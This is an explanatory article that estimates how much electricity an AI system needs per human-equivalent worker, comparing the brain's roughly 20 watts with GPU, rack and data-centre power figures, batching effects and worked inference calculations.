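# Energy per human-equivalent worker: the human brain compared with AI accelerators

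## What does it mean to compare a brain's power with an AI's?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. The chips that run large AI models draw hundreds of watts each, and AI companies install them by the hundred thousand. Comparing the two means estimating how much electricity an AI system needs to do what one person does at work, and how many such artificial workers a given power supply could support. Published estimates range from less than the power of one brain to more than a hundred times as much. Some of that spread comes from real differences between chips and between models. A good deal of it comes from people meaning different things by "what one person does", and clear definitions can remove that part without any new measurements.

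### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which something uses energy. It is measured in watts, and one watt is one joule per second. A kilowatt is a thousand watts, a megawatt is a million, and a gigawatt is a billion, which is the scale of a large power station. Energy is power multiplied by time. Electrical energy is usually measured in watt-hours, and one watt-hour is one watt used for one hour, or 3,600 joules. The US Energy Information Administration's guide *Measuring electricity* gives the example of a 40-watt bulb, which uses 200 watt-hours in five hours. A 20-watt brain uses 160 watt-hours in an eight-hour working day.

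A machine can draw far more power than a brain and still use less energy on a job if it finishes soon enough. A 2,000-watt computer that finishes in one minute uses about 33 watt-hours. If the same job takes a person four hours, their brain uses 80 watt-hours.

### How an AI model runs

An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic that AI models require. Leading examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. One accelerator at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about the same as a countertop microwave, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. That figure is for the chip alone. All-in power adds the chip's share of the power used by ordinary processors, networking and cooling, and of electrical losses.

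Developers use accelerators for training models and for inference, which means running a trained model. A language model reads and writes text in tokens. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. Many models also use electricity to produce reasoning tokens that the user never sees. Engineers therefore often quote a system's electricity use in joules per output token, including the electricity used to read the input.

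An instance is one running copy of a model, handling one stream of work. Operators almost never give an instance its own chip. To produce a token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights (the billions of numbers fixed during training) from memory, and fetching them for fifty instances takes about as much work as fetching them for one. Operators therefore use batching, which groups many instances so that each pass over the weights produces one token for every instance in the group. A laptop with one user has no other users to share the pass with. Hazy Research's *Intelligence Per Watt* (2025), a Stanford study of running models on personal devices, lists batching among the advantages of large central data centres.

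### Why 20 watts against 700 misleads

Techopedia, a technology reference site, compares a 12-watt brain with a computer with a powerful consumer GPU that draws around 650 watts, and concludes that the machine uses over 50 times the energy. It also cites Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that draws about 700 watts. These wattages are reasonable for the hardware, but nobody has shown that one GPU corresponds to one person. Treating them as equivalent can overstate an AI's power use, because a data-centre chip may serve dozens of instances at once, each accounting for only part of the 700 watts. It can also understate it, because the largest models do not fit in one chip's memory and operators have to spread them over several.

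The comparison also depends on how fast the AI works. 01.me's blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) rates an AI instance as much faster than a person at work on code and documents, but no faster, and sometimes slower, at operating desktop software.

Some invented figures show how much speed matters. Suppose a 700-watt chip runs 70 instances, so that each accounts for 10 watts, half the power of a human brain. If an instance does a job in a tenth of the time a person needs, it does the work of ten people and uses 1 watt per human-equivalent worker (the amount of AI activity that yields the same output as one person working at normal speed). If it takes ten times as long as the person, the figure is 100 watts, even though the chip draws the same power.

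### Three meanings of "equivalent"

The simplest definition of an AI worker is an instance, or a fraction of one, that produces words as fast as a person does. That speed depends on which words are counted. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, collects several estimates. Typing runs at about 1.2 tokens a second and silent reading at 5.3. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner put a person's internal monologue at about 1.7. Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, allowed 13.3 as a deliberate over-estimate of all the writing, thinking and speaking one person does. The blog 01.me assumes 57.6 million tokens over a 160-hour working month, which is 100 a second. The same hardware would therefore count as over 80 times as many workers under the typing benchmark as under the blog's.

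Another approach is to ignore text and estimate how much calculation a brain performs, measured in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) per second, or FLOP/s. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2020 report quoted in *Counting AGIs*, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. Advait Madhavan of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, quoted in IFLScience's *The human brain runs on 20 watts of power*, put the brain at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a thousand times higher. Carlsmith's condition about software is important because a computer that matches the brain's FLOP/s does no useful work if its software is poor, while one with excellent software might need far fewer FLOP/s than a brain.

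The remaining definition is based on the resources an AI uses to complete a task that takes a person an hour. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* draws on software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can handle. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a one-hour task.

The same analysis applies each definition to the chips that OpenAI had available for inference in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that these chips were equivalent to 480,000 H100s and produced perhaps 19 trillion tokens a day.

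| Meaning of "equivalent" | What one worker amounts to | Workers on the same hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Text at human thinking speed (380 words a minute) | 240,000 tokens per eight-hour day | 80 million |
| Completed work (METR's software tasks) | 0.8 to 8 million tokens per eight-hour day | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Brain-equivalent computation | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s around the clock | about 100,000 |

Epoch AI combined the two token-based methods into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It describes the brain-based figure as 500 times smaller than its own, but the numbers in the post give a ratio of about 70. Even that overstates the disagreement a little, because the brain-based row counts machines running around the clock, while the other rows assume eight-hour days. On an eight-hour basis, the brain-based figure would be roughly 350,000 workers.

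A simple explanation for the gap between text speed and completed work is that the model uses more tokens than a person would for the same task. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 used between 3 and 33 tokens for each token's worth of human thought. *Counting AGIs* proposes a correction for this, which it calls capabilities per token. A model that scores 0.001 needs a thousand times as many tokens as a person to reach the same result. The correction can also go the other way. Epoch AI gives the example of translation, where GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest.

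Completed work is the best basis for this comparison, because employers pay for output and the economy depends on it. But it can only be measured for jobs the AI can finish, and no number of tokens will complete a job that is beyond the model's ability. Epoch AI explicitly said that 7 million digital workers could not take over the jobs of 7 million employees.

### The power ratio

To put a brain and an AI on one scale, divide the energy the AI uses on a task by the hours a person needs for it, and compare the result with the brain's 20 watts:

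**Power ratio = (AI energy for the task ÷ human hours for the task) ÷ 20 W**

Suppose a report takes an analyst four hours, and an AI system produces one just as good using 400 watt-hours. The AI then uses 100 watts per human-equivalent worker (400 watt-hours divided by four hours). A brain uses about 20 watts, so the power ratio is about 5.

The formula does not include the time the AI takes. A system that uses 400 watt-hours on a task draws 800 watts if it finishes in half an hour and 50 watts if it takes eight hours, but the ratio is 5 either way. Speed can still affect the ratio indirectly, because an operator who wants each instance to run faster usually puts fewer of them in a batch, which raises the joules per token and therefore the ratio.

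The ratio of the AI's power to the brain's is the energy per token in joules, multiplied by the number of tokens that stand in for an hour of human work, then divided by the 3,600 seconds in an hour and by the brain's 20 watts. The thinking-speed definition counts an hour of human work as 30,000 tokens. At one joule per token, a round number for illustration, that gives 8.3 watts and a ratio of 0.4. The completed-work definition uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens, which gives a ratio of 1.4 to 14. So the same model on the same chip can use less than half the brain's power or about 14 times as much, depending on the definition.

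The ratio can also be calculated from chip time. The blogger caseymilkweed estimated in *Compute as People* that half an hour on an H100 does the work of one hour of expert labour. At 700 watts, that is 350 watt-hours per human hour, or 17.5 times the brain's 20 watt-hours, before cooling and other overheads. The figure is crude because the half-hour was derived from API prices (what developers pay to use a model) and chip running costs, not measured electricity use, and it covers only tasks that models could already solve.

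### From watts to numbers of workers

Once the watts per worker are known, the number of workers follows:

**N = supply × share used for inference ÷ watts per human-equivalent worker**

Supply here is all the electric power available to AI data centres, so the watts per worker should be all-in watts. The formula includes the inference share because developers also use their chips for research and training. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* tracks this split by company, and Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2025 inference share at about 44%. With one gigawatt of supply, an inference share of one half and the analyst's 100 watts per worker, N is 5 million.

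That is 5 million at work at any given moment. A full-time employee works about 40 of the week's 168 hours, so a nonstop AI worker fills 4.2 full-time posts. Estimates that skip this conversion are not directly comparable with those that make it. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) counts an agent as one continuously running session of a model, and converts its projection of 1.9 billion agents on an efficient model into 8 billion full-time workers. This conversion accounts for hours worked but leaves open how much an agent gets done in an hour.

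The number of copies is also easy to confuse with the number of workers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, describes a leading company running about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, which is equivalent to 50 million workers if counted by amount of thinking. *Counting AGIs* favours this second count, on the grounds that one AI at ten times human speed is more like ten workers. That seems right for total output, but it leaves out that one very fast worker can finish a long chain of dependent steps in a week when fifty ordinary workers can't.

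People want to know N for several reasons. One is to predict economic growth. If a shortage of labour holds growth back, AI that fully substitutes for people would let the workforce expand as fast as companies can add chips, and Epoch AI notes that the number of chips can double in a year while the human population cannot. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman describes an economy run by abundant AI labour, starting from machines that match the brain's 20 watts. Another reason is to predict the pace of AI research. Seven million AI workers would add little to the world's labour force but would far outnumber the staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI put at around 10,000 people in 2025. Arguments that human-level AI could outnumber or overpower people also require an estimate of how many copies could run at once. *Counting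 AGIs* argues that if AI stalls at about human level, the size of the first AI population would largely determine how much society changes.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* questions whether anyone would care if a brain-like program used 10,000 times the brain's power, since the electricity would still cost less than the local minimum wage. That is true where electricity is cheap. The program would use 200 kilowatts, which costs $14 an hour at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. But a gigawatt would run only 5,000 such programs.

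## How much power does a human brain use?

The 20-watt figure in the power ratio comes from measuring what the brain takes out of the blood. This method suits the brain unusually well because the brain burns almost only glucose and stores very little of it, so the blood has to supply glucose about as fast as the brain uses it.

### From blood samples to watts

In the 1940s Seymour Kety and Carl Schmidt worked out how to measure blood flow through the brain of a conscious person. A volunteer breathed a little nitrous oxide for about ten minutes while the researchers took blood from an artery and from the jugular vein, which drains the brain. The faster blood flows through the brain, the sooner the gas level in the vein catches up with the level in the artery, so the researchers could calculate the flow from the two sets of samples. Multiplying the flow by the difference in oxygen between artery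 and vein gives the brain's oxygen use. Each minute, about 50 millilitres of blood pass through every 100 grams of brain and lose about 3.5 millilitres of oxygen.

BioNumbers' *Average rate of oxygen consumption of the brain*, an entry in a database of biological quantities, applies that rate to an average brain of 1,400 grams and gets 49 millilitres of oxygen a minute, almost 20% of what the whole body uses at rest. Burning glucose releases about 21 joules for each millilitre of oxygen, so:

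**49 ml per minute × 21 J per ml ≈ 1,030 J per minute ≈ 17 W**

The same calculation with glucose gives a higher answer. Basic Neurochemistry's *Substrates of Cerebral Metabolism* (1999), a textbook chapter, puts the brain's glucose uptake at 31 micromoles per 100 grams per minute (a micromole is a fixed number of molecules, and a micromole of glucose holds about 2.8 joules). For a 1,400-gram brain:

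**434 µmol per minute × 2.8 J per µmol ≈ 1,215 J per minute ≈ 20 W**

The gap exists because the oxygen the brain uses is enough to burn only 26 of the 31 micromoles of glucose it takes in. According to Basic Neurochemistry, nobody knows exactly where the other 5 go. Some probably leave the brain as lactate and similar compounds, in amounts too small to detect in the blood, and some must become building material for cells. So the brain releases roughly 17 of the 20 watts in the fuel it takes in.

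Researchers can also map glucose use inside the brain with positron emission tomography (PET). They inject a slightly radioactive imitation of glucose, which cells absorb and begin to process as they would glucose. This tracer gets stuck after an early chemical step, and a scanner detects the radiation from wherever it has collected. PET therefore tracks only the first stages of glucose use and can't show whether the cell went on to burn the glucose with oxygen (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025, *The metabolic costs of cognition*). A wattage calculated from PET measures fuel intake, like the 20 watts above.

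### Why sources give 10, 12, 17 or 20 watts

Jamadar and colleagues estimate that the human brain uses about 17 watts, while Balasubramanian (2021), in *Brain power*, puts the figure at about 20. The estimates differ because one is based on the brain's oxygen consumption and the other on its glucose consumption. Balasubramanian notes that the computer he was typing on needed 80 watts.

Many popular sources get 20 watts by taking 20% of the roughly 100 watts that a whole body uses, without measuring the brain themselves. The result therefore depends on the figure for the body. In Hypertextbook's *Power of a Human Brain*, a diet of 2,400 kilocalories a day corresponds to 116 watts, which makes the brain's share 23.3 watts. That is probably too high, because the 20% share applies to a body at rest, and a day's food also fuels physical activity.

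Some of the 10-watt figures count only the energy that reaches ATP, the molecule that powers most of a cell's work. Cells make ATP using energy from glucose, but they capture only about half of that energy and the rest turns into heat, so 20 watts of glucose yields around 10 watts of ATP. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) cites a 1989 calculation by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle that starts from 10 watts of "usable" energy, which fits this reading. It also quotes the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who gives the brain's consumption as about 10 watts without that qualification. The full 20 watts is the fairer number to compare with AI, because a data centre's electricity use also includes the energy its power supplies waste as heat.

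The 12-watt figure seems to come from lower estimates of the brain's calorie needs. National Geographic's *You're a Dim Bulb* asked Bill Leonard, who studies the evolution of the human brain at Northwestern University, about the claim that the brain uses 10 watts. He said 10 watts, or about 207 kilocalories a day, would support a brain of about 1,000 grams, at the low end of the modern human range. He estimated that an average brain of 1,300 to 1,400 grams needs 250 to 300 kilocalories a day, or 12 to 15 watts. Per gram, that is 15 to 25% below the direct measurements of oxygen use, which are the better guide.

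Leonard's reply also points to brain size, the main reason power use differs among healthy adults. At the measured rate of glucose uptake, a 1,000-gram brain would use about 14 watts and a 1,600-gram brain about 23. Age matters too. Jamadar and colleagues report that the brain can take up to half of the body's basic energy needs in early childhood, and that its glucose use gradually declines in healthy ageing, mostly in the frontal and temporal regions. These differences have little effect on the comparison with AI. Moving the baseline from 20 watts to 17 raises the power ratio by 18%, whereas the number of tokens GPT-5 needs for an hour of human work varies by a factor of ten.

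### Where the energy goes

A neuron uses energy even when it is not firing, because it constantly pumps sodium out and potassium in to maintain a voltage across its outer membrane, called the resting potential. When it fires, a brief electrical pulse called a spike runs down its axon, the long fibre that connects it to other cells. At the synapses, where the axon meets those cells, the spike triggers the release of a chemical transmitter (most often glutamate), which lets ions flow into the receiving cell. Pumps must then use energy to push the ions back out. The cell also uses energy for housekeeping, such as rebuilding its internal skeleton and making new membrane.

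Attwell and Laughlin (2001) produced the energy budget that most later work starts from. They used anatomical and physiological data on rodent grey matter, the tissue that contains neurons' cell bodies and most synapses, to estimate how much energy each step of signalling takes. Spikes accounted for 47% of signalling energy, the effects of glutamate on receiving cells for 34%, resting potentials for 13% and the recycling of glutamate for 3%. Attwell and Laughlin assumed that an average neuron fires four times a second.

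*The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) adapts these estimates to the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Human neurons have axons and dendrites (the branches that receive signals) about 2.5 times as long as a rat's, and they form more synapses, so Lennie estimated that one spike takes 2.4 billion ATP molecules, 3.3 times as many as in a rat. He then used the cortex's total energy supply to estimate how often its neurons spike. The cortex takes up enough glucose to make about 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules a minute. Blocking the sodium–potassium pump with a drug cuts the brain's energy use by about half, so he assigned the pump half of the ATP, or 1.7 × 10²¹ molecules a minute. Maintaining resting potentials takes 1.3 × 10²¹ of those. The rest is enough for each of the cortex's 19 billion neurons to fire an average of 0.16 spikes per second, or about one every six seconds.

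By Lennie's estimates, maintaining resting potentials uses 38% of the cortex's energy (28% in neurons and 10% in glia, the brain's supporting cells), spikes and the currents they set off use 13%, and nearly all of the rest goes to functions unrelated to signalling. Lennie's figure for spikes conflicts less with Attwell and Laughlin's 47% than it seems to, because their percentages leave out the non-signalling functions and are calculated for neurons that fire 25 times as often.

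Both budgets probably overestimate the energy used by the spike itself. *Synapses*, a 2022 review, explains that Attwell and Laughlin extrapolated this energy from the giant axons of squid, which let in far more sodium than mammalian axons do. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a review from December 2025, reports measurements in which sodium entry was only 25% above the theoretical minimum. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* adds that both studies probably assumed too low a chance that a spike releases transmitter at a synapse, and so underestimated the energy synapses use. In the newer grey matter budget that Jamadar and colleagues use, synaptic transmission is by far the largest item.

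| Use of energy | Attwell and Laughlin, rodent grey matter | Lennie, human cortex | Newer budget in Jamadar and colleagues, grey matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting potentials | 13% | 38% | 20% |
| Spikes | 47% | 13%, including synaptic currents | 9% |
| Synaptic transmission | 34% | counted with spikes | 49% |
| Transmitter recycling and calcium | 6% | under 2% | 12% |
| Housekeeping | left out | about half | 11% |

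White matter, which consists mainly of long-distance wiring, has a very different energy budget, with 58% going to resting potentials, 24% to housekeeping and only 18% to signalling. *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* (Engl, Jolivet and colleagues, 2016) examined what housekeeping involves by blocking one process after another in slices of young rats' brains and measuring how far oxygen use fell. Turnover of the two main parts of the cell skeleton accounted for 25% and 22% of the slices' oxygen use, and making lipids for 18%, while protein synthesis accounted for little.

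These disagreements don't change the 20-watt total, which comes from blood measurements, because the budgets only divide it up. They do matter for comparing a chip with only the part of the brain that "computes". Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, tried to isolate that part by separating communication, which carries information from one place to another unchanged (as the optic nerve does), from computation, in which a neuron combines its inputs into an output of its own. They estimated that cortical computation uses 0.2 watts of ATP and long-distance communication more than 20 times as much. In the version published in 2021, they lowered the computation estimate to 0.1 watts and put communication at 3.5 watts, 35 times as much.

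Using 0.1 watts for the brain in the power ratio would be a mistake. It would make every AI system look 200 times worse, while the AI's power figure would still include all the electricity its chips use to move data between memory and processor. The 0.1 watts also covers only the cortex, which Lennie estimates uses 44% of the brain's energy.

### How little thinking adds

Hard thinking barely changes the brain's power use. Jamadar and colleagues reviewed the imaging research and estimated that goal-directed thought uses about 5% more energy than rest, or 1 watt on a base of 20. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) gives the example of someone watching television after an exhausting day, whose brain still uses nearly as much energy as it did at work.

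In the 1950s, Louis Sokoloff, Kety and their colleagues used the nitrous oxide method to study young men doing mental arithmetic. The men's pulse and blood pressure rose, but their brains' oxygen use did not. Marcus Raichle's *The restless brain* (2015) credits them with this observation and says the increase during tasks is often less than 5%.

Energy use changes much more in individual regions than in the brain as a whole. Lennie notes that glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about 50% when a person goes from darkness to rich, flickering images. But the visual cortex is a small part of the brain, and the regions that are most active at rest become less active during a task, which offsets some of the increase. In one scanning study that Jamadar and colleagues describe, most of the change in brain metabolism and connectivity came when people began the task, and harder versions added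 only a little more.

Lennie's figures suggest why the brain works this way. If cortical neurons fired ten times as often on average, the cortex would need more than twice its present energy. At any moment, the supply can support strong firing (10 spikes in a fifth of a second) in only about one cortical neuron in 312, and only if the others stay silent. Energy has to move to the regions a task needs, because the total hardly grows.

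The brain is also active at rest. Raichle cites estimates that 60 to 80% of the brain's energy goes to signalling even without a task, though he advises caution about them. Some of this activity consolidates memories. Jamadar and colleagues describe theoretical work suggesting that constant background activity keeps neurons ready to respond, and that a less active brain would use less energy but be slower to start tasks.

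Sleep lowers the brain's power use. *From a Demand-Based to a Supply-Limited Framework of Brain Metabolism* reports that a region's glucose use can fall to half its waking rate in deep sleep. But *Basic Neurochemistry* describes patients in a deep coma from low blood sugar whose brains still used nearly 60% of the normal amount of oxygen.

### The energy cost of an hour's work

The brain's power is nearly fixed, so it uses about as much energy in an idle hour as in a working one. The energy per hour of work therefore depends on whether idle hours are included. Counting only the hour worked gives 20 watt-hours. But a worker's brain also needs energy outside working hours. Ignoring the modest dip during sleep, 20 watts for all 8,760 hours of a year is about 175 kilowatt-hours. A full-time employee works around 1,800 of those hours, so the total is about 97 watt-hours per hour worked, nearly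 five times as much as when idle hours are excluded.

One could also argue for a much lower number, about 1 watt. The person will be alive and awake whether or not they take the job, so the work adds only the extra 5%.

The choice changes the result a great deal. Take the AI system from earlier that uses 100 watt-hours for work that takes an analyst one hour:

| Brain energy counted | Per hour worked | AI energy ÷ brain energy |
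|---|---|---|
| Only the extra energy for thinking | 1 Wh | 100 |
| The brain during working hours | 20 Wh | 5 |
| The brain all year round | 97 Wh | about 1 |

The all-year figure is the right one for estimating the energy needed to sustain a workforce of brains, and the 1 watt-hour figure is right for estimating what an extra hour of thought adds to an existing person's energy use. Most published comparisons, and all the power ratios here, use the middle row, which counts the brain's 20 watts only during working hours. This matches how AI energy is measured, by the energy used for the task itself. It excludes the roughly 80 watts used by the rest of the body and the energy used in raising a person. Dividing a power ratio by 4.9 converts it to the all-year basis.

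## How much electricity does one running AI instance draw?

An AI instance's power draw is its share of the power used by its chips and the building around them. That share ranges from about 12 watts to 5 kilowatts, depending mainly on how many instances the hardware serves at once. Long inputs and high speeds both reduce the number of instances.

### From chip to facility

Nvidia rates its H100 chip at 700 watts and each GPU in the newer GB200 at up to 1,200 watts. For Rubin, the next generation, *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* (Tom's Hardware) gives a rating of 2,300 watts, up from an earlier figure of 1,800. These ratings are thermal design power, the heat the cooling system must be able to remove during sustained heavy use. A chip turns practically all its electricity into heat, so the rating is also roughly its maximum sustained power draw.

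A GPU also needs ordinary processors to supply it with data, along with memory, network switches and power supplies. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, says a server with eight H100s draws about 10.1 kilowatts. That is 1,260 watts per GPU, of which the GPU itself accounts for only 56%. Nvidia's newer systems join 72 GPUs in one rack so that they can run a very large model together. The GB200 NVL72 draws 132 kilowatts, or 1,830 watts per GPU, according to TweakTown's *AI servers of the future*. For the Vera Rubin NVL72, the server maker Supermicro allows 227 kilowatts per rack, or 3,150 watts per GPU, in its data centre plan, *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from another server maker, 2CRSi, gives a range of 190 to 230 kilowatts or more.

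The building also uses power for cooling and loses some when converting grid power to the low voltages that chips use. Engineers measure this overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average PUE of 1.09 for Google's data centres, while Spheron assumes about 1.4. Supermicro's plan reserves 5 megawatts for 1,152 Rubin GPUs, or about 4,340 watts per GPU. The racks take 3,150 of those watts, which leaves about 1,200 for cooling, losses, equipment outside the racks and any safety margin.

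The table puts these figures on a per-GPU basis. The second and third rows are calculated from the sources' totals.

| Watts per GPU | H100 | GB200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rating | 700 | 1,200 | 2,300 |
| With its share of the server or rack | 1,260 | 1,830 | 3,150 |
| All-in, at a PUE of 1.09 | 1,380 | 2,000 | 3,440 |
| All-in, less efficient or more cautious design | 1,760 | 2,570 | 4,340 |

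A calculation from the other direction gives similar answers. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Ma and colleagues, 2026) puts accelerators at 50 to 70% of a data centre's power, so total power per chip should be 1.4 to 2 times the chip's own. Elsworth and colleagues measured a factor of 1.72 for Google's AI service, including idle reserve machines. Multiplying the chip ratings by 1.72 gives about 1,200 watts for an H100, 2,060 for a GB200 and 3,960 for Rubin. As a rule of thumb, total power per chip is a little under twice the chip's rating.

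### Rated, provisioned and measured power

These are all planning figures, and real chips often draw less. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) notes that inference power varies with the workload and generally stays below the rated peak. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, read the power sensors on a server with eight H100s, whose combined limit is 5,600 watts. With one request running, the chips drew 1,700 to 1,900 watts for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and 3,200 watts for a dense model, which uses all of them. Fully loaded runs drew about 1.5 times as much on average, which suggests 2,600 to 2,900 watts for the mixture-of-experts models, or about half the rated limit.

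A data centre still has to reserve power for the peaks, and this provisioned power usually covers the whole facility. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, warns in *Energy per token* against mixing joules-per-token figures based on provisioned power with those from chip sensors. The provisioned figure includes cooling and power delivery, while the sensors cover only the chips.

Measured energy, scaled up to include the rest of the facility, is right for comparing the energy of a task with a brain's. Provisioned power is better for working out how many instances a grid connection can support, because the operator can't promise the same power to two racks that might both need it. SemiAnalysis' *Tokens per megawatt* uses provisioned power for that reason. The gap between the two measures may narrow, because Nvidia offers software that moves unused power between racks within a fixed site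 budget, starting from an allocation of 227 kilowatts per Rubin rack.

### Why batching divides the power

A language model handles a request in two stages. It first processes the whole input in parallel, a stage called prefill. The chip fetches each weight from memory and uses it on thousands of input tokens, so arithmetic limits the speed. The model then generates its output one token at a time, a stage called decode, because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip has to fetch the weights again for every token but does very little arithmetic with them, so it spends most of its time waiting for memory.

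Batching fills that waiting time by sharing each pass over the weights among many instances. Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, works through a model with 70 billion weights stored at 4 bits each. One pass over the weights moves 35 gigabytes, which takes about 1.1 joules in the type of memory that data-centre chips use. A single user needs all of that energy for each token, but when 32 users share the pass, it comes to about 0.03 joules per token for each user.

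Yang and Armour measured how much energy batching saves. They served seven model configurations on the eight-H100 server, first at full load and then one request at a time. Without batching, the server's output fell by a factor of 11 but its power draw fell by a factor of only 1.5, so each token took 6.6 times as much energy on average. That ratio ranged from 2.9 to 18.5 across models and tasks. An unbatched instance uses the whole server, so it drew between 1.7 and 3.2 kilowatts, not counting the server's other parts or the building.

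An AI instance running on a small machine draws less power but can still use a lot of energy per token. Adolf uses Apple's measurements of a Mac Studio desktop, which peaked at about 300 watts and generated 19.7 tokens per second with a 27-billion-parameter model. That is at most about 15 joules per token, for a much smaller model than the leading AI companies offer.

Batching has limits because instances share the weights but not their context. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Each instance has its own cache, and the chip must read through it for every new token. The caches also take up memory, which limits how many instances fit.

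Developers can therefore save energy by shrinking either the weights or the cache. The paper *Position* (2026) collects results for models with around 65 billion weights on H100s. The standard set-up used about 3.5 joules per token in batches of eight. Storing the weights at 4 bits reduced that to 1.2 joules. Compressing the cache instead made room for batches of 24 and reduced it to 1.1 joules. The paper projects that both techniques together would use 0.35 joules per token.

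### A worked example: one rack, 11,000 instances

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives enough detail to follow the calculation for Kimi K2.6, a recent open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, running on a GB200 NVL72 rack. The model has a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, and it compresses its cache. Each request in the main example has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

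The rack needs about 1 millisecond of arithmetic to read the 8,000 tokens in each request. Fetching the weights for this stage takes 0.9 milliseconds for the whole batch, so arithmetic is the bottleneck once the batch has more than a few requests.

Writing 1,000 tokens requires reading the model's weights 1,000 times. The rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so each pass over the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds and all 1,000 take 868 milliseconds, whether the batch has one request or hundreds. Each request adds only about 0.5 milliseconds to the total for reading its own cache.

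The rack can do both jobs at once, using its idle arithmetic units to read new requests while its memory is busy with the writing of earlier ones. The time for a batch is then whichever total is longer, arithmetic or memory traffic:

**Time for B requests ≈ the larger of 1.5 × B ms and 869 + 0.5 × B ms**

The two are equal at a batch of about 869. Below that, adding requests makes each token cheaper because more of them share the passes over the weights. Above it, arithmetic is the limit and further requests only make everyone wait longer. Dividing the rack's 132 kilowatts by its output shows the effect on energy:

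| Requests in the batch | Output tokens per second | Joules per output token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 109,000 | 1.2 |
| 300 | 294,000 | 0.45 |
| 869 | 667,000 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | 667,000 | 0.20 |

These are ideal figures. Epoch AI's fuller calculation treats attention, which relates each token to earlier ones, separately and includes speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them in a single pass. It gives a little over 600,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI then compared its predictions with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture. The best fit assumed that chips reach 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, with a 5-millisecond delay at each step. With those corrections, the rack produces about 400,000 output tokens a second.

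Epoch AI does not convert this into power per instance, but the rest is division:

**132,000 W ÷ 400,000 tokens per second ≈ 0.33 J per token**

**0.33 J per token × 35 tokens per second ≈ 12 W per instance**

Epoch AI chose 35 tokens a second, about 26 words, as roughly the slowest speed that users find acceptable. At that speed, one rack runs about 11,400 instances, and each instance's share of the rack's power is 12 watts. Cooling and electrical losses raise that share to between 13 and 16 watts.

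A trillion-weight model can therefore answer questions faster than anyone can read, on less power than a brain. But 12 watts is probably a favourable estimate. It assumes that the rack is always full, and it extrapolates from benchmark runs on systems much smaller than a full rack. Before the corrections, Epoch AI's model overestimated the speed of those runs by a factor of five on average, though by less for the fastest ones. The estimate also depends on the size of the model, and Epoch AI guesses that Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. However, actual power use could be lower than the calculation assumes, because it uses the rack's full power, and Yang and Armour's measurements suggest that busy chips can draw much less than their rating.

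### What long inputs do

An AI agent that edits software or searches through documents needs far more than 8,000 tokens of context. Epoch AI repeated its calculation for longer inputs and estimated how many tokens the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce in each case. If a single rack slows down in the same proportion, the power per instance rises steeply:

| Input tokens per request | World output, tokens per second | Joules per output token | Watts per instance at 35 tokens per second |
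|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 0.33 | 12 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 1.1 | 39 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 13 | 460 |

Output falls fortyfold between the top row and the bottom one, although the input is only 16 times as long. This is partly because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so its arithmetic grows with the square of the input length. Longer caches also slow token generation and leave room for fewer instances. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate that this last effect halves the tokens a chip produces per watt each time the context window doubles. In their example, an H100 with a 64,000-token context can hold only 16 instances. At the chip's 700-watt rating, that is 44 watts each before any overhead.

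Batching also helps less when a request is mostly input, because the chip must still do the arithmetic for every input. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues tested this in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026), using H100 and H200 chips and 10-token answers. Batches of 16 cut the energy per output token by a factor of 6.31 with a 512-token context, but by a factor of only 1.17 with a context of about 4,000 tokens.

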